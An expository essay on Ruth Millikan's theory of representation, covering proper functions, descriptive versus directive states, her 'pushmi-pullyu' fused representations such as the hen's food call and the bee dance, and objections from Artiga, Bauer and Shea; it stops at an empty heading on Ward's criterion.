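# Practical Inference and the Separation of Beliefs from Desires in Millikan's Theory of Representation

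## Describing, directing and Millikan's theory of representation

Ruth Garrett Millikan is an American philosopher of mind, language and biology. She holds that thoughts and sentences get their meaning in much the way that hearts and kidneys get their functions, from what earlier things of the same kind did that kept the kind in existence. Philosophers usually explain an action by citing a belief and a desire. For example, Anna walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes that there is coffee there. Millikan argues that the simplest representations describe a fact and direct an action at once, and that separate beliefs and desires came later. She thinks they came later because a state that only describes, or only directs, is useless to an animal until the animal can combine it with a state of the other kind to work out what to do. Her argument depends on her theory of what a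 representation is and what makes one representation a description and another a direction.

Millikan, born in Philadelphia in 1933, studied philosophy and science at Oberlin College and took her doctorate at Yale in 1969 under Wilfrid Sellars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which gave her the Rolf Schock Prize in logic and philosophy in 2017, notes in *Ruth Millikan* (2017) that very few women became philosophers at the time. She spent most of her career at the University of Connecticut. Her first book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), gives the fullest and densest account of her theory. The argument about beliefs and desires comes from her sixteen-page paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). She returned to the subject in lectures in Paris in 2002, which became *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). In a review, Shea (2008) thought that book perhaps the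 best single place to get an overview of her ideas.

### One list, two uses

Millikan starts from an example by Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher who wrote *Intention* (1957). In Anscombe's version, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both say "butter" and the basket holds margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, whereas the detective should make exactly that change to his. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", the term used in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*.

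Millikan shortens the story to a single grocery list that could serve either as shopping instructions or as an inventory. Used for shopping, the list is a *directive* representation: it shows what to do, and if list and grocery bag differ, the fault lies in the bag. Used as an inventory, it is a *descriptive* representation: it shows what is the case, and if the two differ, the fault lies in the list. Desires are the standard example of the directive kind and beliefs of the descriptive kind. (In other writings she uses the grammarians' words "imperative" and "indicative" for the same pair.)

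Whether the list describes or directs depends on how it ought to relate to the groceries, not on what is written on it. In Anscombe's story, this depends on what people intend, since one person means to buy what is listed and the other means to record what is bought. Intentions can't explain why a state of an animal's brain describes or directs. Nobody assigned the state a job, and it would be circular to explain what makes it a desire by citing the animal's intentions, since an intention is already a representation of the kind that needs explaining. Millikan therefore needs a sense of "ought" that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and she finds one in biology.

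### Proper function

In Millikan's vocabulary, a *proper function* is what things of a certain kind have done in the past that explains why things of that kind still exist. Her example is the eyeblink reflex, which is triggered whenever an object comes too close to the eye. Most blinks may keep nothing out, but animals still have the reflex because a few blinks did, so its proper function is to keep foreign matter out of the eye. Something can therefore have a proper function that it seldom performs.

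A thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a broken can opener may be unable to open cans, yet pumping is still what the heart is for and opening cans is what the opener is for. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, uses these cases against the philosopher Robert Cummins, who analysed a thing's function as what it is able to contribute to some larger system. She says that by that standard, clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle. They do function as rainmakers there, but they have no purpose.

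Her definition, which she calls rough, has two parts. First, an item has the function F if it is a reproduction (a copy of a copy, for instance) of earlier items that did F partly because of features it shares with them, and if it exists because they did F. Second, an item has the function F if a device whose function is F produced it, and such devices normally perform F by producing items like it. She calls functions of the second kind *derived* proper functions, and much of her theory depends on them. A chameleon's skin, for example, contains a mechanism that hides the animal from predators by matching its colour to the surroundings. The mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever worn, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because it gets that function from the mechanism. The same holds for beliefs and desires. No one's ancestors survived by believing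 that persimmons cure mumps, but on Millikan's theory that belief still gets a function from the mechanisms that form beliefs and use them.

Having a function in this sense also doesn't require having a goal in mind. Millikan describes someone who trains another person to blink by rewarding each blink with a smile. The blinking then acquires the biological purpose of producing smiles, though the blinker may never think of that purpose, even unconsciously.

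Millikan herself raises the obvious objection to defining function by history. Suppose a cosmic accident produces an exact molecular double of a living person. The double's heart beats like any other, but because it has no ancestors, her definition implies that it does not have the function of circulating blood. Most people would say that it does. Millikan accepts this result. She says that her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and is meant to explain what underlies the things we call functions, not to match how we would use the word in every imaginable case. In the actual world, nothing nearly as well organised as a human body lacks the right kind of history. Her reply is fair if the definition is meant to help explain real animals, which is all the argument about beliefs and desires requires. Shea objects separately that it is still far from clear whether functions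 like those in biology extend directly to words and other products of culture. This objection bears more on Millikan's theory of language than on her account of what goes on inside an animal, where natural selection and learning supply the history.

### Producers, consumers and error

On Millikan's theory, a representation stands between two mechanisms that have evolved, or learned, to work together. A *producer* makes the representation. A *consumer* uses it, and the consumer's success depends on the representation being correct or, if it is directive, on carrying it out. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, illustrate this with beavers, which slap their tails on the water when danger is near. The slapping beaver is the producer, and the beavers that hear the slap and flee are the consumers. Slapping and fleeing have spread together because beavers that fled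 at a slap escaped predators, and to explain those escapes one has to mention that danger was near when the slap sounded. Millikan holds that the slap represents this condition.

Fleeing beavers also need oxygen, but the slap does not represent oxygen, because slaps vary systematically with danger and not with oxygen. A slap at a different time and place corresponds to danger at that time and place. The honeybee's dance, by which a returning forager sends other bees to nectar, follows a richer rule of the same sort. In Shea's version, a vertical dance with three waggles sends the watching bees, say, 150 metres towards the sun. Such flights helped hives to survive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents nectar at that spot. If the dance is rotated, the location it represents rotates with it.

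Among beavers and bees, the producer and the consumer are different animals. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan asks the reader to imagine the producer, the map and the mechanism that interprets the map all inside one organism, and calls the result a primitive cognition, though not necessarily a conscious one. The scheme is harder to check inside a single organism. Ryder and his co-editors report that Peter Godfrey-Smith points to work on rat navigation suggesting that the rat's brain contains no map-reader distinct from the map. Millikan concedes that there need be no separate reader, and that the producing and consuming systems may share parts and may each play several roles at once, so "consumer" names a role in a process rather than a dedicated part of the brain.

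Millikan's theory explains how a representation can be wrong. She takes the demand for such an explanation from Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who made representation a central question and held that a distinguishing feature of minds is that they can be directed at what does not exist. If a slap represented whatever reliably goes along with slaps, and beavers often slapped at drifting logs, then the slap would represent danger-or-a-log, and a slap at a log would not be a mistake. On Millikan's theory it is a mistake, because the other beavers dive when there is no danger, and slaps have been useful only when there was danger. A slap would still represent danger even if false alarms outnumbered true ones, as wasted blinks outnumber useful ones.

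If the consumer settles the content, a creature can represent something it cannot detect. Ryder and colleagues mention a case from the philosopher Paul Pietroski in which a creature responds to the light of dawn with an inner state that is useful only because there are no predators where that light is. By Millikan's account the state represents the absence of predators, which many readers find hard to accept because the creature detects only light. Millikan answers that beliefs about the future also concern things the believer cannot yet detect, and that the example sounds wrong mainly because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs to some mechanism inside it. After this reply, the result seems less odd, but still somewhat odd. Karen Neander, another philosopher who explains content by function, prefers to say that sensory systems have the function of producing states that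 carry information about what sets them off. Millikan thinks this leaves Neander without a good account of representations that are true by accident.

### The two definitions

Millikan can define Anscombe's two roles in terms of functions and consumers, without mentioning anyone's intentions. She also uses the term *satisfaction condition* for the state of affairs that would make a representation true, if it is a belief, or fulfilled, if it is a desire.

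Millikan defines a directive representation as one with the proper function of guiding its consumers so that "they produce its satisfaction condition". She compares it to a blueprint. A descriptive representation has a truth condition, which is the condition to which it "adapts its interpreters or users in the service of their proper ...". This condition must hold for the users, when properly guided by the representation, to do their own jobs in the way they are designed to.

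As Millikan points out, her definitions of directive and descriptive representations are not symmetrical. A representation is directive if it has the function of bringing something about. It is descriptive if some condition must already obtain for its users to succeed, which doesn't depend on the representation's own function. A single state could therefore meet both definitions. It is harder to say whether a state could be descriptive without also being directive.

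Millikan's example of a belief is her own belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The consumer here is whatever in her makes decisions and guides action, and one of its functions is to help fulfil her desires, such as the desire to stay dry. The belief leads her to the closet, and if the closet is empty she gets wet, even though her decision-making worked as it should. She also uses the belief in inference, for example to conclude that Susan has returned the umbrella. If the closet is empty but Susan left the umbrella on the porch, this conclusion is true only by luck. For the inference to yield truth because her cognitive systems are well designed, there has to be an umbrella in the hall closet. Both uses of the belief require the same fact, which is why that fact is its truth condition.

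Millikan grants that most desires may never be fulfilled, and some cannot be. Someone may want to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square equal in area to a given circle, which mathematicians have proved impossible. This raises a worry, which the eyeblink case partly answers, about how fulfilment can be the function of such a desire if no desire of that kind has ever led to its own fulfilment. Its function is derived from the systems that make and use desires. Their function is to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit their owner and then, when circumstances allow, to move the owner to fulfil them. These systems exist because this has sometimes worked. A desire to square the circle comes from the same systems, so it too has the function of being fulfilled, even though that is impossible. Millikan adds that wanting it to rain tomorrow is also a desire,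 even though the mechanisms that help to fulfil desires will have played no part if it does rain.

### No content without an attitude

Millikan writes that there is "no such thing as content without mood or attitude". An attitude is something like believing or desiring, and mood is its counterpart in grammar, as in the difference between "The window is open" and "Open the window". On her view, a representation gets its satisfaction condition from its function or from the functions of its users, so it has no content apart from what it is for. This reverses the natural way of thinking about a belief that the window is open and a desire for it to be open, which is that the content comes first and the mind adds believing or wanting to it. For Millikan, what the belief and the desire seem to share is an abstraction from two complete states, each of which already has its role.

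This view has an important consequence for beliefs and desires. If content depends on role, a state with two roles can have two different contents. The function of the beaver's slap is to get other beavers to safety, and relative to that function its content is that they take cover. The slap does its job only if there is danger, and relative to that condition its content is that danger is near. It is a single signal that meets both definitions, so we need not treat it as a report with an order attached. Millikan calls such a representation a *pushmi-pullyu*, after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's *Doctor Dolittle* stories.

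## Pushmi-pullyu representations

Millikan holds that a pushmi-pullyu representation, or fused state, is more than a descriptive and a directive representation put together. In her 1995 paper she calls such states "more primitive than either". This is partly a claim about what an animal needs to use them, and most of the disagreement is about that part.

### The hen's food call

Her main example is the call a hen gives her chicks when she finds food. The call is rapid and high-pitched, and the hen pecks as she makes it. According to the review *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare*, chicks need this help because when very young they peck indiscriminately at food and other things, and they learn little by trial and error.

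Millikan assumes that natural selection has favoured the hen's food call for only one effect on chicks, which is to bring them to the food so that they eat. The call's directive content is therefore roughly "come here now and eat". Chicks that ran to a calling hen got fed because there was food where she was calling, so the call's descriptive content is roughly "there is food here now".

As with the beaver's slap, the two contents differ because one is the condition for the signal's success and the other is the effect the signal is supposed to have. For the hen's call, the condition is that food is on the ground before any chick moves, and the effect is that the chicks then gather there and eat. Either can fail without the other. If a fence keeps the chicks from the grain, the description is true but the direction goes unfulfilled. If the hen calls over bare gravel and the farmer happens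 to scatter grain there before the chicks arrive, the description was false when she called, but the chicks still come and eat, so the direction is fulfilled. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that this way of assigning contents makes every representation a fused state, both descriptive and directive. (Teleosemantics is the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain content by biological function.)

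Millikan assumes that the hen's call "connects directly with action" in the chick. She assumes that the chick does not first form a belief that there is food over there, call up a desire to eat, and work out that going there would satisfy the desire, as we would say Anna does when she goes to the kitchen. The chick can do without these steps because the place of the call varies with the place of the food, and the chick runs to wherever the call comes from. If the hen finds food by the gate, the chick goes to the gate. This takes a mechanism that turns the direction of a sound into a direction of running, but not one that combines facts and goals.

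Millikan calls this assumption reasonable but cites no evidence about chicks for it, and some researchers would resist it. *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, contrasts an older view of animal signals as reflexive responses with the view that some signals are *referential*, meaning that they refer to things in the environment and evoke a mental representation of them in the hearer. To test whether a signal is referential, researchers play recordings of it and look for a tight correlation between the events that normally prompt it and what the hearers do. *Cognitive Components of Vocal Communication* reports, for example, that Geoffroy's marmosets foraged and fed more after recorded food calls than after control recordings. But chicks that worked as Millikan supposes would show the same correlation, so playback can show that a call carries information about food but not whether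 the hearer holds that information as a belief.

The research on chicks is a stronger challenge to her other assumption, that the call has a single function. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* describes an experiment by Wauters and Richard-Yris in which chicks fed more after a hen's feeding display, mainly at the same source as the hen, and went on feeding after the display had ended. The review also states that the display helps chicks learn which foods are palatable. If selection favoured the call partly for this reason, it also has a teaching function and benefits the chick beyond the run to the hen. The real call could still be a fused state, but it would be less simple than the one in Millikan's example.

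*Cognitive Components of Vocal Communication* notes that chickens also call more for foods they prefer, so the hen's appetite has some influence on the call. On Millikan's theory, this influence alone doesn't make the call a report of her appetite. The chicks' success depends on the food, not on how much the hen likes it, unless her liking is a good guide to how well the food will nourish them.

### The bee dance

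The honeybee's dance represents nectar at a certain place and directs the watching bees to fly there. In Artiga's simplified version, a single dance means both that there is nectar 800 metres away towards the sun and that the bees should fly 800 metres towards the sun and gather it. If the dance changes, both contents change together. There is evidence that a watching bee first marks the nectar on an inner map, but Millikan still counts the dance as fused, so long as bees use the mark only to fly to the spot.

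Fused states can have much less structure than this. In *Some Different Ways to Think*, Millikan (2008) gives the limiting case of the nerve signal that triggers a blink, which varies only in when it occurs. Its timing corresponds both to when something is approaching the eye and to when the eye should close.

Even the dance has little structure compared with a sentence. As Millikan points out, no change to the dance would make it about anything other than the position of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. Bees also cannot dance that there is *no* nectar in some place. In an English sentence about nectar 800 metres from the hive, we can replace "hive" with "oak tree" or add "not". The dance has no part that stands for the hive, so there is nothing to replace. Any English translation therefore gives the dance more structure than it has. The same is presumably true of the hen's call.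 We can translate it as two English sentences, "There is food here now" and "Come here now and eat", but this is no reason to think that the call has two parts.

### Why a fused state is not a conjunction

Millikan argues that a chick can respond to the hen's call without the practical inference that separate descriptive and directive states would require. She therefore denies that the call is a compressed form of "there is food here, and come and eat it".

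In 2020 the philosopher Mark Bauer explained more exactly what it means for a fused state not to be a conjunction. He uses two logical operations that work for any conjunction. *Simplification* derives A from "A and B", and *addition*, in his use of the word, builds "A and B" out of A and B. If a fused state is not a conjunction, an animal can do neither with it. This gives a test for a state with a descriptive content A and a directive content B. If the animal can isolate A and combine it with a separate belief that if A then C to conclude that C, it can use A as a premise in its own right, so the state is a conjunction.

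Suppose that a chick hears the call and simply runs to the hen. Nothing in this suggests that it has detached any part of the call's content. Now suppose that another chick has learned that food on the ground attracts rats. It hears the call, concludes that there will soon be rats by the gate, and stays away. This chick has taken "there is food by the gate" out of the call and used it for a purpose unrelated to coming to eat, so by Bauer's test the call did not produce a fused state in it. Bauer allows that a more advanced animal might use a whole fused state in an inference. He rules out only taking the state apart or assembling it from pieces.

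One might object that getting A out of a state doesn't show that A was part of it. Someone can conclude from a photograph of a street that it was raining, but the photograph isn't a conjunction of statements. Similarly, an animal might respond to a fused state by forming a new, purely descriptive one. Bauer answers that simplification in a mind is just this. Forming a new state with the content A from a state with the contents A and B, and then reasoning with the new state, has the same function as simplification in logic. Millikan can't easily insist on a difference in inner structure, because on her own theory how consumers use a representation determines its kind. She applies this standard herself when she says that the mark on the bee's map is fused if the bee uses it only to fly to the spot.

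### Two senses of "primitive"

When Millikan calls fused states more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive ones, she means partly that they need less machinery. A chick that responds directly to the call needs hearing, legs and a connection between them. A chick that stored facts and goals separately would also need a way to combine those facts and goals. She also thinks that fused states evolved earlier. This is a different claim, because simpler traits sometimes evolve later. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut but descend from worms that had one.

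Millikan supports the historical claim with a single remark. She writes that organisms often become more complex by turning structures that serve several purposes into structures that each serve one, and she infers that we should expect beliefs, which are dedicated to facts, and desires, which are dedicated to goals, to have come later than fused states. This makes her order of events a reasonable first guess, but hardly more than that. She says only that this happens "often", and she gives no example or source. Evolution also sometimes goes the other way. Mammals have fewer separate skull bones than the early fishes from which they descend, partly because some of the bones fused.

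Millikan's better argument is that the two kinds of state need different machinery. If a purely descriptive state is useless to an animal until the animal can combine facts with goals, selection would not have favoured such states before then, whereas fused states would have been useful from the start. But this makes the claim that fused states came first only as strong as the claim that separate states need inference.

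### Intentions and social norms

Millikan thinks that fused states persisted after animals developed beliefs and desires. She writes that if a fused state could serve some purpose as well as separate states, our first hypothesis should be that it still does. She applies this to humans, and her main examples are intentions and the way we understand social norms.

Suppose that Maria intends to spend Friday in Leeds. Her intention is directive, since its job is to get her to Leeds. But many philosophers also hold that no one can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. To philosophers who recognise only beliefs and desires, this looks like a question about the concept of intending, but Millikan suggests that it is a fact about brains. Maria's brain already contains a representation of what she is going to do, and she needs to take this into account when, say, a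 friend invites her to lunch on Friday. A second copy to serve as a description would waste space, so natural selection would favour using the first one for both purposes. This is plausible, but brains don't always avoid duplication. The visual cortex, for instance, contains many maps of the same visual field.

Millikan distinguishes intentions from the simpler fused states. The hen's call describes one thing, food on the ground, and directs another, coming to eat it. In an intention the two contents coincide. Maria's intention, for example, both directs and describes her being in Leeds on Friday. Intentions also work in the opposite direction from perception. In the simpler cases, differences in the animal's surroundings affect what it does, whereas differences in Maria's goals affect the future she expects.

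An intention seems to fail Bauer's test, because Maria turns down the lunch by reasoning from the premise that she will be in Leeds. But Millikan could reply that Maria hasn't detached anything. Because the two contents are the same, she uses the whole state as a premise, which the test allows, and the state still moves her to buy a train ticket. This seems a good reply, but Maria can use her intention in this way only because she can plan, and planning takes a good deal of machinery. So if intentions are fused states, some fused states aren't primitive in the sense of being simple to use, and there is no reason to think that these states came early either.

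Millikan's examples of pushmi-pullyu representations include statements of norms, such as "We don't eat peas with our fingers", which a parent uses both to tell a child how people behave and to get the child to behave that way. Some norms apply to everyone in a society, such as driving on the right or waiting in a queue. Others go with a role, such as the norm that the chair of a meeting calls it to order but doesn't vote. Many norms exist because people do better when they coordinate, which requires each person to play a part and expect the others to play theirs. Millikan proposes that we grasp "what one does" or "what a teacher does" in thoughts that provide the motive and the expectation together. She adds that the same mechanism would spread norms that coordinate nothing, such as the rule that women wear skirts and men wear trousers. In her view, some other sentences have the same double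 function. An officer who says "You will report to the CO [commanding officer] at 6 am sharp" gives the soldier an intention directly, without first giving him a desire from which to work out what to do.

Millikan says she is seriously proposing this as a possible neural mechanism, but her evidence is mainly how naturally people fall into their roles. A belief about what others do, together with a desire to fit in, could produce the same behaviour. People can also separate the two sides of a norm. A boy who eats peas with his fingers to annoy his parents is relying on his knowledge of what one does. Millikan accepts that modern people have more sophisticated ways of thinking that separate the two sides. She thinks these supplement the fused kind, which still governs much of what we do without reflection.

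### How much fused states explain

Bauer accepts that fused states help to explain the behaviour of simple organisms, which make up most of the living world. However, he argues that they explain little or nothing about signalling among complex animals, human thought and language, or the perception of *affordances*, J. J. Gibson's term for opportunities for action. These include most of the cases to which Millikan extends the notion. Bauer's position has some force, because fused states are meant to explain how an organism can fit its behaviour to its surroundings without inference. If a creature can reason from facts and goals, beliefs and desires may explain its behaviour just as well, so we may not need fused states.

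Millikan could reply that a creature that can reason doesn't have to reason about everything. In *Some Different Ways to Think* she takes up Daniel Dennett's image of the mind as a tower in which each level rests on older ones. She suggests that subsystems within human beings may still use all the simpler kinds of representation, and that the more sophisticated kinds are for the projects of the whole person. We still blink, and adrenalin in the blood still signals that a burst of activity is needed and prepares the body for it. In the 1995 paper she also mentions cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys that fire both when a monkey is about to pick up food in a certain way and when it sees another monkey do so. She speculates that imitation in children may depend on states that picture what someone else is doing and direct the child to do the same. The cells show that seeing and doing share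 machinery, but not that a single state has both functions. This reply works best for blinking and perhaps for imitation. It helps little with intentions and norms, since these belong to the whole person and we reason with them all the time.

She could also say that fused states needn't be rigid. *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* (Danón, 2016) separates "pure" fused states, which trigger a fixed response automatically, from more complex varieties in Millikan's work that allow more flexible responses. If so, flexible behaviour is not enough to show that an animal has gone beyond fused states, but it is also harder to show that an animal is using them. In an experiment proposed by Lurz and Krachun, which Danón discusses, a chimpanzee watches someone put grapes into two glass containers, one of which makes its grape look bigger and the other smaller. A human competitor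 who hasn't seen this then chooses between them. If the chimpanzee expects him to take the grape that merely looks bigger, Lurz and Krachun would conclude that it credits him with a fused state, something like "this is a large grape" and "grab it and eat it" at once. Danón concedes that the chimpanzee could just as well be crediting him with an ordinary perception. Bauer's doubts about complex animals are hard to answer with evidence of this kind.

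Bauer also thinks that fused states are at best borderline cases of representation, because they work without inference. Following Wilfrid Sellars, Millikan's teacher, he understands inference broadly, as any process that functions like a move in a language. Millikan's theory doesn't require representations to take part in inference, so a bee dance can qualify. But in the later essay she writes that the simplest such structures "hardly deserve the title 'representations'" and are certainly not thoughts, and she calls them "intentional icons" instead. So the disagreement about blinks and bee dances is largely about what to call them.

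## Purely descriptive and purely directive states

The notion of a fused state is useful only if some states aren't fused. Millikan's standard examples of unfused states are ordinary beliefs and desires. A purely descriptive state would be information that an animal stores without a particular use for it. Suppose Anna remembers that her neighbour keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. She may use this to let herself in and water the plants, to let in the neighbour's son when he is locked out, or to warn the neighbour about burglars, or she may never use it. The memory doesn't determine which of these she will do. But all these uses depend on the key being under the flowerpot, so by Millikan's definition that is what the memory describes.

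A purely directive state would be a goal that its owner doesn't yet know how to act on. Suppose Anna wants to play the cello but has no cello and doesn't know any teachers. Her desire determines what would count as success, but she can't act on it until she learns a relevant fact, such as that a shop in town rents cellos.

Some wishes are idler than this, such as Anna's wish that she had started the cello as a child, which nothing she does now can bring about. Millikan could treat this wish like the desire to square the circle, as the product of systems whose function is to form desires and move people to fulfil them. But regrets may not come from those systems. If people still have regrets because regrets have led them to choose better the next time, the function of Anna's wish is to improve her later choices, and it may have no function of being fulfilled. Millikan's definition classifies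 states by their history, so an idle wish may not be a directive representation of what the person wishes for, even if it feels like a desire.

Hunger both describes and directs by Millikan's definition, though it looks like a simple desire because it moves an animal to eat. Animals feel hungry when their bodies are short of food, and eating in response helped their ancestors because of that shortage. Hunger therefore also describes the body as short of food. But a state can have both roles and still need help from other states before the animal can act on it. A rat that is hungry in a strange room still has to find out where the food is. The chick can act on the hen's call without inference because the call describes the fact the chick needs, which is that there is food where the hen is.

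### Artiga's argument

Artiga argues that Millikan's theory leaves no room for purely descriptive or purely directive states. If he is right, beliefs and desires are each both descriptive and directive, and there is no separation to explain.

His argument uses Millikan's notion of a *Normal explanation*, with a capital N. This is an explanation of how things of some kind managed to perform their function on the occasions when they did perform it. A Normal explanation of how hearts circulate blood mentions a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one would include where the impulses come from, and a complete one would have to include gravity. Millikan's theory relies on the least detailed version, since otherwise almost every representation would have gravity as part of its content. With this notion, Artiga's argument has four premises:

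1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making the state when some condition obtains, and the consumer has the function of bringing about certain effects.
2. For every representation, therefore, there is a condition that the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success must mention. There are also certain effects that the representation has the function of getting its consumer to bring about.
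3. A representation describes the condition that this explanation must mention.
4. A representation directs its consumer to bring about the effects that it has the function of getting the consumer to bring about.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. Anna's memory of the spare key, for example, describes the key as being under the flowerpot. It also has the function of helping her do something, whether that is opening the door, helping the son or warning the neighbour. By the fourth premise, the memory directs her to do one of these things, so it is fused.

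Artiga concludes that, on Millikan's theory, representations *necessarily* have both a descriptive and a directive role. The theory is an account of what representations are, roughly as chemistry is an account of what water is, so whatever follows from it holds of any possible representation. Artiga thinks we could perhaps accept that all actual representations happen to have both roles, but it is much harder to accept that a pure desire, or a pure order such as "Close the door!", is impossible.

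Artiga also thinks that the argument removes the main reason for believing in fused states. He compares Millikan's view with what he calls the Simple Account, on which simple representations only describe. Fused states are attractive because they seem to explain where directive content comes from. On this explanation, it was there from the start and later separated from descriptive content. If the two can't separate, the explanation fails and the Simple Account does just as well. Artiga leaves open whether we should give up fused states or change the theory of content. He suggests that his argument explains why Millikan finds fused states almost everywhere, including in perception, in human intentions and in the use of words like "rude".

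The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Millikan defines a directive representation as one with the function of guiding its users so that they produce *its satisfaction condition*. Artiga replaces the satisfaction condition with any effect that the representation is supposed to have. But a belief might have useful effects, none of which is its satisfaction condition. Artiga's reading does have some basis. When Millikan classifies the hen's call as directive, she reasons directly from the effect that selection favoured. She also says that she assumes the notion of content in the 1995 paper, having explained it elsewhere. So the definition alone doesn't show which effects of a belief we should leave out.

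One might leave out all the effects on the ground that a belief has no *particular* effect. David Papineau holds that an inner state loses its directive content when it is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour, and Millikan writes something similar in *Varieties of Meaning* about perceiving properties for no practical purpose "settled in advance". Artiga answers with an imaginary case in which beavers respond to a tail slap in many ways. Some hide, some run away, some go to attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop to consider what to do. The slap still represents danger, because these responses were useful only when there was danger. But we can work this out only by starting from a definite set of responses and asking what made them useful. Without such a set, there would be no fact about whether the slap represents danger or something else. Artiga concludes that every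 representation has a set of effects it is supposed to have, even if the set is very broad.

He also uses Millikan's treatment of perception against her. Millikan thinks that when an animal perceives the layout of its surroundings, it represents ways of moving within them, such as walking on a path or grasping an object. She counts this as directive because there is no point in representing what one can do unless one sometimes does it. But a perceived layout allows many actions, so she can't easily claim that a state that allows many actions directs none of them.

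A last option would be to hold that only "basic" representations are fused. Artiga replies that some feature of basic representations would then have to explain why their content is different. That feature can't be simplicity, because Millikan counts "We don't eat peas with our fingers" as fused, and using that sentence requires knowing English. Millikan also holds that the simplest signals and human thoughts lie on a continuum, and compares treating those signals as representations to treating zero as a number.

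### Replies to Artiga

The argument's weak point is the step from "this belief has a range of useful effects" to "this belief directs its owner to bring about something in that range". An order to open the door, or help the son, or warn the neighbour, or do anything else for which the key's location is useful, would give Anna no guidance, because nearly anything she did might comply with it.

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) makes a more exact version of this objection. On Shea's theory, the content of a state depends on how the state helps explain the system's success in producing certain outcomes, such as those that natural selection or learning has reinforced. A long list of alternatives joined by "or" is a poor candidate for such content, because it is unlikely to explain why any one outcome came about, and no plausible procedure for choosing what to do would include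 a step that represents it. Artiga's reading would also give very many different beliefs the same directive content. Shea thinks Millikan can reply in a similar way, because she derives directive content from the most immediate Normal explanation of the behaviour.

Millikan has replied in print that Artiga misunderstands her, and that his summary of her theory omits central features that are incompatible with his argument. One feature missing from his four premises is the rule by which changes in a representation correspond to changes in something else. If the bee dance changes, the place where there should be nectar changes with it, and so does the flight. Suppose Anna's memory were of a key under the doormat instead. The place it represents would change, but what she did would change only if she had some goal to which the key was relevant, such as getting in, in which case she would lift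 the mat instead of the flowerpot. A rule maps the memory to the location of the key, but no rule maps the memory alone to anything she should bring about.

This seems a good answer for beliefs. It also covers Artiga's imaginary beavers, whose slap would describe danger without directing anything, and lets Millikan treat perception differently. If a gap in a hedge is further to the left, so is the path through it, whatever the animal wants on the other side.

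Artiga's argument is harder to answer for desires. He holds that any state with directive content also has descriptive content, because any explanation of how the consumer succeeds must include some circumstance. Anna's desire for coffee, for example, leads to coffee only if there is coffee to be had. Millikan can set this circumstance aside, as she does the beavers' need for oxygen, since people don't want coffee more when there is more of it. But thirst does vary with how much the body needs water, and drinking helps because the body needs water. So thirst seems to describe a need as well as direct drinking, and hunger is similar. Millikan could accept that these bodily drives have both roles. This does little harm to her view, provided that other desires, such as Anna's desire to play the cello, are purely directive.

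Bauer instead defends fused states by arguing that the reasons for believing in them don't depend on any particular theory of content. We need them to explain how simple organisms fit their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, so if Millikan's theory of content conflicts with this, he thinks the theory is at fault. This protects fused states but doesn't answer the objection, because Artiga had left open the option of changing the theory of content, and Bauer in effect takes it. We would then need another account of what makes a belief purely descriptive. Without one, Millikan's claim that beliefs and desires came later has no clear meaning. Millikan's own reply, with the rule made explicit, is better because it shows how a belief can be purely descriptive on her theory.

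### Shea's criterion

Shea offers another account of the difference. A state directs its system to produce a condition if the state's *producing* that condition is part of the explanation of the system's success. A state describes a condition if the condition's *obtaining* when the state occurs is part of that explanation, in a way that doesn't depend on the state producing it. In both cases the explanation must be direct, so it can't rely on some other condition that correlates with the state.

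The restriction in the definition of descriptive content prevents a problem like Artiga's. Suppose an organism has a state with the content "get sugar". When this state occurs, the organism becomes more likely to get sugar, and getting sugar helps explain why the state exists. Without the restriction, the state would automatically describe the organism as getting sugar, and every directive state would also be descriptive.

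The restriction still allows some states to have both roles. When a person raises an arm, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced before the senses have detected that the arm is up. These muscles are responding to the motor command, which is directive because it raises the arm. The command is also descriptive, because the balancing movements are useful only if the arm is going up, and they would work just as well if the signal had only detected the arm's movement instead of causing it. Maria's intention to be in Leeds also has both roles, since it gets her there and she plans around it.

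Shea agrees with Millikan that the bee dance is fused, but he finds pure states in quite simple systems. When we learn a new face, for example, the state that represents the person need not lead to any behaviour, so it is purely descriptive. He also discusses work by Mante and colleagues (2013) on the prefrontal cortex, in which the task is to respond left or right to a stimulus according to its main colour in one context and its main direction of movement in another. One pattern of brain activity represents the context and another represents both colour and movement. The brain combines them into a third pattern, which drives the response. This third pattern also correlates with a fact about the stimulus, roughly that it is mostly red or mostly moving left. But Shea denies that the pattern describes this fact, because the other patterns track colour, movement and context more closely, and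 the vaguer fact adds nothing to the explanation. He therefore counts the third pattern as purely directive.

Whether a state is pure therefore depends on what else is in the system. The same reasoning might apply to thirst. If one brain signal registers that the body is short of water and produces a separate state whose job is to get the animal to drink, then the signal describes the shortage and the separate state need only direct the animal's behavior. If a single state does both jobs, it is fused.

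Shea also considers Millikan's 2004 criterion, on which a directive state is pure if it produces behaviour until the system detects that the goal has been reached. A person looking for her keys, for instance, stops when she finds them. Shea accepts that a system that compares its goal with its present state in this way can have pure directives, but he doesn't think the comparison is necessary. A system can bring something about without checking whether it has succeeded, and the state that drives the left or right response probably works this way.

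### Ward's criterion and the hen's call

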